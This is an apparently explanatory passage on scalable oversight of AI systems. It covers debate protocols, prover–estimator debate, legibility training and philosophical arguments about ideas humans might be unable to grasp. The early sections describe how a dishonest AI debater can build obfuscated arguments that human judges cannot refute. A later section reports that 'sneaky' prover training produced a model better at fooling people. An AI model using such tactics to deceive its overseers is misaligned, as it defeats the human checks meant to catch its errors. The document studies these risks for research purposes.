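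They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. A quick test proves that it isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. Suppose Alice insists that it is prime. She picks some number X and says that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. Bob knows that she is wrong, but to say where, he would have to know on which side of X a factor lies. If he could always tell, about a thousand such answers would lead him to the smaller factor, and he would have factored the number. So he can only say that her argument must contain a mistake somewhere, and Alice can say the same about his proof that the number isn't prime.

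Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would work, because Bob could explain to the judge that factoring is much harder than checking his proof. But in debates about physics problems, they found dishonest arguments that looked just like honest ones. To build one, a debater chooses several supporting claims, each of which is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. Suppose the debater uses ten such claims as premises. If the answer is wrong, about five of them will be false, and possibly neither side will know which.

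The judge can't reject an argument just because it is long, since an honest one may also need many steps. But if the judge is 99% sure of each of 100 steps, and doubts about different steps are unrelated, the chance that all the steps hold is only about 37%. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an honest argument which is short in terms an AI system can judge may be too long to write out in terms a person can judge.

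Barnes and Christiano think human experts are rightly 90% confident in many more answers than they could prove to a layperson step by step. Some of that confidence comes from concepts and instincts acquired through long experience. If good philosophical judgement also depends on such concepts and instincts, an honest debater may be unable to defend a correct view in a form that the judge can check.

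In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a modified form of debate called prover–estimator debate. According to a summary published by AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, the problem is that a dishonest debater can with little effort produce an argument that an honest opponent would need enormous computing power to refute. Under the new rules, the opponent does not have to find the flaw. The prover divides a claim into smaller claims, and the estimator says how likely each one is to be true. The prover must then pick an estimate and say whether it is too high or too low, and the two debate that claim.

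Suppose a dishonest prover offers an argument with 100 steps, one of them false, and neither the prover nor the estimator can identify the false step. The estimator can rate each step 99% likely to be true. The whole argument then has a 37% chance of being sound, so it doesn't establish its conclusion. The prover could gain only by identifying which estimates were wrong, and it can do that no better than the estimator.

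The theory's main assumption is that an honest prover can find a stable argument, one in which small changes to the estimates barely affect the conclusion. An honest argument of 100 steps that all have to be true isn't stable, because the same 99% estimates would leave its conclusion just as doubtful. The prover would need several lines of support, so that the conclusion would still hold if one of them were in doubt. The new rules therefore make it harder to win with an obscure falsehood, but they don't help someone whose only argument for a truth is long and unstable. Nobody knows how many truths in philosophy or strategy have stable arguments. The theory also assumes that the estimator has about as much computing power as the prover, and that the judge can settle the smallest claims correctly.

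### Training models to be easy to check

Another approach is to train a model to produce legible reasoning, meaning reasoning that a weaker judge can check. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with school mathematics problems. They trained a small network, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct, and a larger model to play two roles. In the helpful role, the larger model was rewarded when the verifier accepted a correct solution, and in the sneaky role, when the verifier accepted a wrong one. They then retrained the verifier on the new solutions and repeated the process.

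Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful solutions became more accurate. People with little time to check also got better at judging the helpful solutions, although nobody had trained the model on their reactions. But these people got worse at spotting errors in the sneaky solutions, so the process also produces a model that is good at deceiving people.

When the team rewarded the model only for correct answers, it solved more problems than when it was also trained to be legible, but its reasoning was harder to check. A developer therefore has to choose between a model that is right more often and one whose errors people are more likely to catch. Legibility training could reduce accuracy more when the ideas are unfamiliar, because it discourages any reasoning that the verifier can't follow, including some that is correct.

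As Elasky and colleagues point out, this kind of training aims at legible reasoning rather than true conclusions. The team could pursue both because school problems have known answers, which they used to correct the verifier's mistakes. That correction would not be available in ethics. A developer could train the model on mathematics and hope that it would also reason clearly about ethics, but a clear argument can still start from a bad moral premise.

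### Is checking easier than finding outside mathematics?

All these methods assume that a judge can assess some things they couldn't have produced. Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of debate, argued in 2022 that experience in nearly every field of research and development shows that checking work is much easier than doing it. He was disagreeing with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who doubted that people could check an AI system's contributions to AI safety research.

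Later that year John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, disputed the general idea that checking an answer is easier than producing one. He thinks people get it from NP, a class of problems whose answers are easy to check by definition. One of his objections is that checking can be harder. Anyone can write a computer program that eventually stops, but no general method can check whether an arbitrary program stops, which is known as the halting problem.

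Wentworth's example shows that checking isn't always easier, but people don't usually check work that way. A customer who needs a program that stops can insist on one that comes with a proof that it does. Similarly, a judge can refuse an adviser's conclusion unless it comes with steps the judge can follow. This defence of Christiano's view has the same drawback as training for legibility, because the judge will also reject good ideas that nobody can present in that form.

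The evidence from research is mixed too. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was far easier to check than to find, but expert reviewers of computer science research proposals poorly predicted which ones would work. In such fields, people check ideas largely by trying them. Christiano's generalisation may be right about research and development because researchers can run experiments and wait for results. That gives little reason to extend it to century-long strategy, where nobody can do either before deciding.

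### What makes philosophical reasoning good?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about this problem, thinks philosophy is especially difficult because nobody can explain what makes philosophical reasoning good. Logic gives mathematicians explicit rules for what counts as a proof, so a program can check one. Philosophers recognise some arguments as better than others and sometimes seem to make progress, but they have no agreed account of how they do it. A developer therefore can't write down the standard an AI system should meet, and can't be sure that a system trained to imitate philosophers has learned what makes their best arguments good.

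Derek Parfit's work on population ethics is a good example. He starts with a large, very happy population and supposes that adding people whose lives are worth living, at no cost to anyone else, doesn't make things worse. He also supposes that things get better if everyone then becomes equally well off and total happiness increases. Repeating these two steps leads to a vast population whose lives are barely worth living. If "better than" carries over from one comparison to the next, this outcome is better than the first, a conclusion Parfit called repugnant.

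Lean could check that the conclusion follows, but philosophers disagree about how to respond to the argument. Some accept the conclusion, some reject one of the premises, and others deny that "better than" is transitive. Two AI debaters could agree on every step and still recommend different responses. The judge would then have to decide whether the conclusion is harder to believe than the denial of a premise, and breaking the argument into smaller steps would not settle that.

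Wei Dai has also described philosophy as a debate that may never end, because someone can always produce another argument. In the holiday example, the exchange stops when one side sees that it can't change the judge's mind again. If a philosophical debate has no such point, the winner may depend on when the judge stops listening. A judge can reduce this risk by running the debate several times, varying its length and which side speaks last. If the verdict keeps changing, the debate hasn't settled the question. If it stays the same, that is some evidence for the winning side, though both debaters may have learned the same mistaken assumption from the human-written text they were trained on.

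## Are there ideas that no human could grasp?

Debate and training for legibility help a judge only if someone can explain the reasons for a conclusion in terms the judge understands. Some philosophers and scientists think that no human could understand certain truths, however patiently anyone explained them. Others think this idea makes little sense.

### Length, complexity and missing concepts

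An idea can be too long for a person to take in. At ten seconds a line and eight hours a day, a person would need more than 16 years to read the first version of the Riemann proof. The shortened version from Anthropic's team would take less than a month.

An idea can also be short but too complex to hold in mind. Wolpert points out that people can hold only about seven items in working memory. Suppose a formula predicts a patient's response to a drug from 30 yes-or-no facts, and each fact changes the effect of all the others. The formula may fit on a page, and a doctor can work it out for one patient. But nobody can see how it behaves across the more than a billion possible combinations of facts.

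Finally, an idea may require a concept that people cannot form. Wolpert draws a comparison with the paramecium, a single-celled organism that cannot conceive of a question, let alone understand an answer. This limit differs in kind from limits of length and complexity, which people can often overcome with more time, better notation or a computer, whereas more time would not enable a paramecium to conceive of a question.

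*Epistemic boundedness* (1993) adds abductive limits, which concern how a mind arrives at hypotheses. If people could understand an idea but would never arrive at it, a machine could find the idea and teach it to them.

### McGinn on consciousness

In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn called a mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can never let it grasp that theory. Monkeys are presumably closed to the theory of electrons, even though electrons are real. McGinn argued that people are closed to the explanation of how brains produce consciousness.

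McGinn assumes that some natural property of the brain explains consciousness, and he considers two ways people might find that property. They could look inward, but introspection shows them their experiences without showing how these depend on the brain. Or they could study the brain, but the senses present it as an object in space, and no arrangement of parts in space seems to explain why anything feels like something. Scientists can also infer things they cannot see, but McGinn thinks they do this by extending what they have observed, as when they picture molecules as very small objects. They need only more physical concepts to explain physical observations, so such inference would never lead them to the property that explains consciousness.

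On this view, larger brains would not help our descendants if they still formed their concepts of the world from perception and introspection. The missing theory might even be simpler than theories people already understand.

The step about inference is the weakest. Researchers can look for a theory that explains people's reports of what they feel together with measurements of their brains, rather than the measurements alone. McGinn doesn't show that this could never produce a new concept. He admits that the long failure to solve the problem is suggestive but far from conclusive. In *Mysteries and Scandals*, Pérez (2005) finds that McGinn's main arguments for extending this pessimism to philosophy as a whole are also inconclusive.

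McGinn's argument also gives little reason to think that people could never grasp a machine's proof or Go strategy. He says that mathematical concepts don't seem to depend on perception or introspection, and suggests that a mind that formed all its concepts without relying on either might be able to explain consciousness.

### Fodor's general argument

In *Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor made a more general argument. A mind learns about the world by forming hypotheses and testing them against evidence, and it can consider only hypotheses that its concepts can express. Every mind has a structure that makes some concepts available to it and others not. No other animal's mind can form every concept needed to describe the world, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the human mind could.

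This makes a limit plausible but doesn't show where it lies. A few basic concepts can be enough to express a great many others. Mathematicians can define nearly all the objects they study in terms of sets, using a single basic relation, "is a member of". Every new term in a Lean proof likewise rests on earlier definitions and a few basic rules. An AI system can't use Lean to state a concept that people have no means of expressing, though it can write a definition too long or complex for anyone to use. Each concept vector in AlphaZero is similarly a list of weights that anyone can print, but people have no way to think with it.

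People can also acquire concepts by deferring to experts and instruments. Someone who couldn't define a gluon can still ask how heavy gluons are, because physicists have settled what the word refers to. If deferring to a machine works the same way, people could refer to anything the machine has a concept of. But someone who only defers can't explain the concept or apply it to a new case, so they don't understand it.

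### Wolpert's steps from evolution to mathematics

Wolpert argues that because the brain uses far more energy for its weight than almost any other organ, natural selection should have given our ancestors only as much intelligence as they needed to survive in African forest and savanna. If a full understanding of physical reality requires an ability that neither helped them survive nor came as a by-product of one that did, people lack it.

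The exception for by-products could be large, which weakens this argument. For example, people worked out quantum physics, though nobody needed it to avoid predators. Wolpert recognises the gap and suggests that language, culture and technology expanded human abilities by improving one another. He thinks this process may have enlarged the abilities people began with without adding new kinds. He may be right, but he gives no clear way to tell a new kind of ability from an enlarged old one.

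He also offers what he calls a crude statistical argument that humans very probably lack some ability needed to understand reality, because every other species that has lived lacks one. Laplace's rule of succession, the standard formula he mentions, would put the chance that humans lack no such ability at about one in a billion, given a billion species. But the same calculation would show that humans almost certainly can't write, since no other species can. Other species are a poor sample because humans differ from them in exactly the abilities at issue.

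Wolpert next considers the form of mathematics. Every proof people have written is a finite sequence of statements, each a finite string of symbols from a finite set. Human language has the same form. Wolpert finds it suspicious that a tool for everyday talk should also be suited to describing all of reality. It may seem suited because we understand reality through it, just as an ant that understood the world through scent trails might be impressed by how well they described it.

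A less worrying explanation is that any checker, human or not, can only finish checking a proof that ends. Finite strings can also describe things that people can't picture. For example, people can calculate that a four-dimensional cube has 2⁴ = 16 corners and that its longest diagonal is √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2 times its side. Wolpert accepts that mathematicians can write finite descriptions of infinitely long sentences, but thinks these descriptions only refer to something that people can't grasp directly.

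Even if he is right, this restriction applies to present AI systems too. Claude's proof, AlphaGo's moves and the weights of both systems' networks are all finite strings of symbols, so however strange they are, they aren't examples of what such strings can't express.

Wolpert's essay is also a finite string of symbols, so if such strings are inadequate, his own argument may be too. He replies that this possibility is no reason to reject the argument, just as mathematicians trust their theorems although they cannot prove that their systems are free of contradiction. This reply is fair, but by the same standard, the mere possibility of inconceivable truths is no reason to believe in them.

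### Are people universal explainers?

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be understood. He relies partly on the theory of computation, which holds that even a simple computer can run any program that a more powerful one can, if it has enough time and memory. Similarly, he argues, people can use paper and machines when a human brain is too slow or has too little memory for some explanation.

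A person with "enough time and memory" could carry out a long computation without understanding its result. Suppose a Go program's network needs a billion multiplications to evaluate one position. A person doing one per second, without sleeping, would take almost 32 years to complete every step, and might still not know why the position was good. Deutsch also distinguishes explaining something from calculating it, so he needs the further claim that human creativity can arrive at any explanation, which the theory of computation doesn't establish.

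Fodor made a related point about learning. Modern logic shows that a few basic operations are enough to build a computational process of any complexity, but it doesn't follow that realistic learning could build such a process from experience. Similarly, a brain might in principle be able to represent an idea that no teaching could give it within a lifetime.

Present AI systems run on ordinary computers, so Deutsch's argument is still a good reason to doubt that they have an entirely different kind of thought. But it doesn't show that every idea they use can be made simple enough for people to understand.

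### How a new concept can shorten a proof

If two opposite corners of a chessboard are removed, can 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, cover the 62 squares that remain? Trying arrangements is slow. For comparison, the full board can be covered in 12,988,816 ways. But opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Each domino covers one square of each colour, so the dominoes cannot cover the board. The puzzle would be the same on a board without colours, but colouring it replaces a long search with a short proof.

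In 1936 the logician Kurt Gödel announced a theorem showing that such savings can be enormous. To see how, suppose a system of axioms and rules, S, is strong enough for arithmetic and free of contradictions. Gödel's methods let us write a statement, G, that means "S has no proof of G with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols".

1. Suppose S did have such a short proof. By checking that proof, S could also prove that it exists, which contradicts G. S would then contain a contradiction, and by assumption it doesn't. So there is no short proof, and G is true.
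2. S can still prove G, by going through every string of fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols and showing that none is a proof of it. That proof is hopelessly long, since even 10¹⁰⁰ is far greater than the number of atoms in the observable universe.
3. Now add an axiom that S is free of contradictions. In this stronger system, step 1 can be turned into a proof of G that is short enough to read.

Gödel's own version concerned systems that deal with numbers, then also with sets of numbers, then also with sets of those sets, and so on. At each stage, some statements that were already provable get much shorter proofs. No computable function of the new proof's length, such as its square or 2 raised to that length, limits how long the old proof could be for all of these statements.

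So the right concept or axiom can reduce a proof that nobody could ever read to a few pages, and a machine that found such a concept could make a hopeless problem manageable. But any one system will always have short theorems whose shortest proofs are too long to read.

This doesn't imply that people can't acquire the stronger system. In the example, the added axiom is a single sentence, and anyone who followed step 1 has already used it. A machine working in S would face the same enormous proof as a person, so the theorem doesn't show that machines have an advantage. It also doesn't show that the stronger system shortens proofs of the theorems mathematicians care about. The Riemann proof was cut to less than a two-hundredth of its original length within Lean, so it isn't an example of Gödel's speed-up.

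### Davidson's challenge

In *On the very idea of a conceptual scheme*, the philosopher Donald Davidson (1973) questioned whether the idea of a radically different way of thinking makes sense. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he identified a system of concepts with a set of languages that can be translated into one another. A completely different system would then be a language nobody could translate into ours.

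Davidson argued that people could never have good grounds for saying that someone else's concepts or beliefs were radically unlike theirs. An interpreter notices that a speaker makes a certain sound whenever it rains, assumes that the speaker is usually right about the weather, and guesses that the sound means rain. If no guess of this kind ever worked, the interpreter would have no evidence that the sounds meant anything, and so no reason to call them a language.

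If a machine's output made no sense to anyone, it seems people would have no more grounds for calling it reasoning than for calling radio static reasoning. The strange machines that people actually study are different, because people understand part of what they do.

A machine might take mathematical questions in English and return correct answers in English, but do its working in a notation that nobody can read. The answers could come from a stored list, so their correctness alone wouldn't show that the working matters. Researchers could test this by altering one page of the working and letting the machine continue from there. If the answer is now wrong, and such changes affect related answers in regular ways, the researchers have good evidence that the working contributes to the answers, even though they can't translate it. They could reasonably call it reasoning, or at least calculation.

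Davidson also argued that when only some sentences resist translation, an interpreter can't clearly tell a difference in concepts from a difference in beliefs. This is a good reason not to declare the unreadable notation alien, since it might abbreviate familiar mathematics. But we might still lack a concept it uses, even if we can't tell whether we do.

The Riemann proof is a weaker challenge to Davidson. A Lean expert can interpret any step of it, so no part of it is written in an untranslatable language, even if nobody can yet follow the whole argument.

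Thomas Nagel, whose work McGinn draws on, objected that Davidson's approach ties what exists too closely to what people can recognise. Nagel imagined a world in which everyone had a permanent mental age of nine. They could never understand the equations of electromagnetism, but the equations would still be true. If one of them used Davidson's argument to deny that anyone could have concepts beyond theirs, they would be wrong. The example shows that being unable to recognise a concept doesn't prove there is no such concept, though it doesn't show that any concepts are beyond real people.

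### Machine representations with no human equivalent

In *Beyond Human*, Fazi (2020) argues that neural networks already use abstractions with no human equivalent. A person may recognise a handwritten zero as a vertical oval, while a network detects complicated patterns in a grid of numbers that record how dark each pixel is. Fazi argues that because people and machines share no experience, their ways of abstracting are incommensurable, meaning that there is no common standard for comparing them.

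She borrows the historian of science Thomas Kuhn's distinction between translating a term and interpreting it. Modern chemistry has no equivalent of "phlogiston", the substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought burning materials released. A historian can still learn how those chemists used the word and follow their arguments. Davidson's argument hardly allows for this, because he treats translation as the test of whether people share concepts. Kuhn's distinction also means that people might be able to learn a machine's concept even if no existing word matched it.

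Fazi suggests that people who open the "black box" of a neural network may find nothing that could ever have been translated into human terms. Evidence from chess counts against a strong form of this claim. Researchers found many human concepts inside AlphaZero, and grandmasters improved after studying examples of some of its unfamiliar concepts, though they may not have learned the concepts themselves.

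People can't say how their own brains recognise a zero either. The philosopher Thomas Nickles says more generally that many ordinary human ways of gaining knowledge are alien to the people who use them. So even if a network's intermediate steps have no human equivalent, its conclusion may still be a familiar idea. A child understands what a zero is without knowing how a brain or a network detects one.

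Nickles also places machine learning in a longer history, in which scientific progress has several times challenged what people counted as intelligible. In the seventeenth century, for example, many natural philosophers thought that explaining a motion meant finding something that pushed or pulled by contact. Isaac Newton's gravity acted across empty space, and critics such as Leibniz found this unintelligible. Physicists accepted it because its predictions worked, and students now learn it at school.

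So an idea that seems unintelligible at first may later become intelligible. But people may have accepted gravity partly because they came to expect less of an explanation, not because they understood what Newton's critics wanted to know. Nickles thinks that science leads people deeper and deeper into complexities they can't grasp, and that they can still make progress if they are flexible about their standards.

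### What evidence could settle the question?

As with the grandmasters, a single failure to learn an idea is weak evidence that no human could grasp it. Showing that an idea is beyond human understanding, rather than just hard to learn, would take a pattern of failures that length, complexity and bad teaching don't explain.

Researchers could test whether complexity alone explains why people fail to grasp some ideas. They would take many concepts from a game program and estimate the size of each one, for instance by finding the smallest network that can learn it. They would then teach the concepts to people, giving them plenty of practice and letting them try their own moves. If people failed more often as the concepts got larger, complexity would be enough to explain the failures. But if they learned most concepts of a given size and kept failing at a few that were no larger, those few might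 require something that human minds lack. The size estimate would be imperfect, because a concept that a small network can learn may still be complicated for a brain.

Physics could provide more dramatic evidence, though nobody has found any. Wolpert suggests that some events people call random might be predictable to a mind with greater abilities. For example, physicists can't predict when a particular radioactive atom will decay. If a machine could predict this much better than chance, anyone could check its predictions, and physicists would clearly be missing something. If other machines could learn the method, but generations of physicists tried and failed, the case for a conceptual limit would be fairly strong.

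Wolpert's last proposal is to put the question to our successors, including future AI systems. A bare "yes" would be weak evidence, because the system might be mistaken or merely repeating essays like his. A more informative test would be to ask the system for an idea it thinks people can't grasp, have it use the idea to produce results people can check, and see whether anyone manages to learn it.
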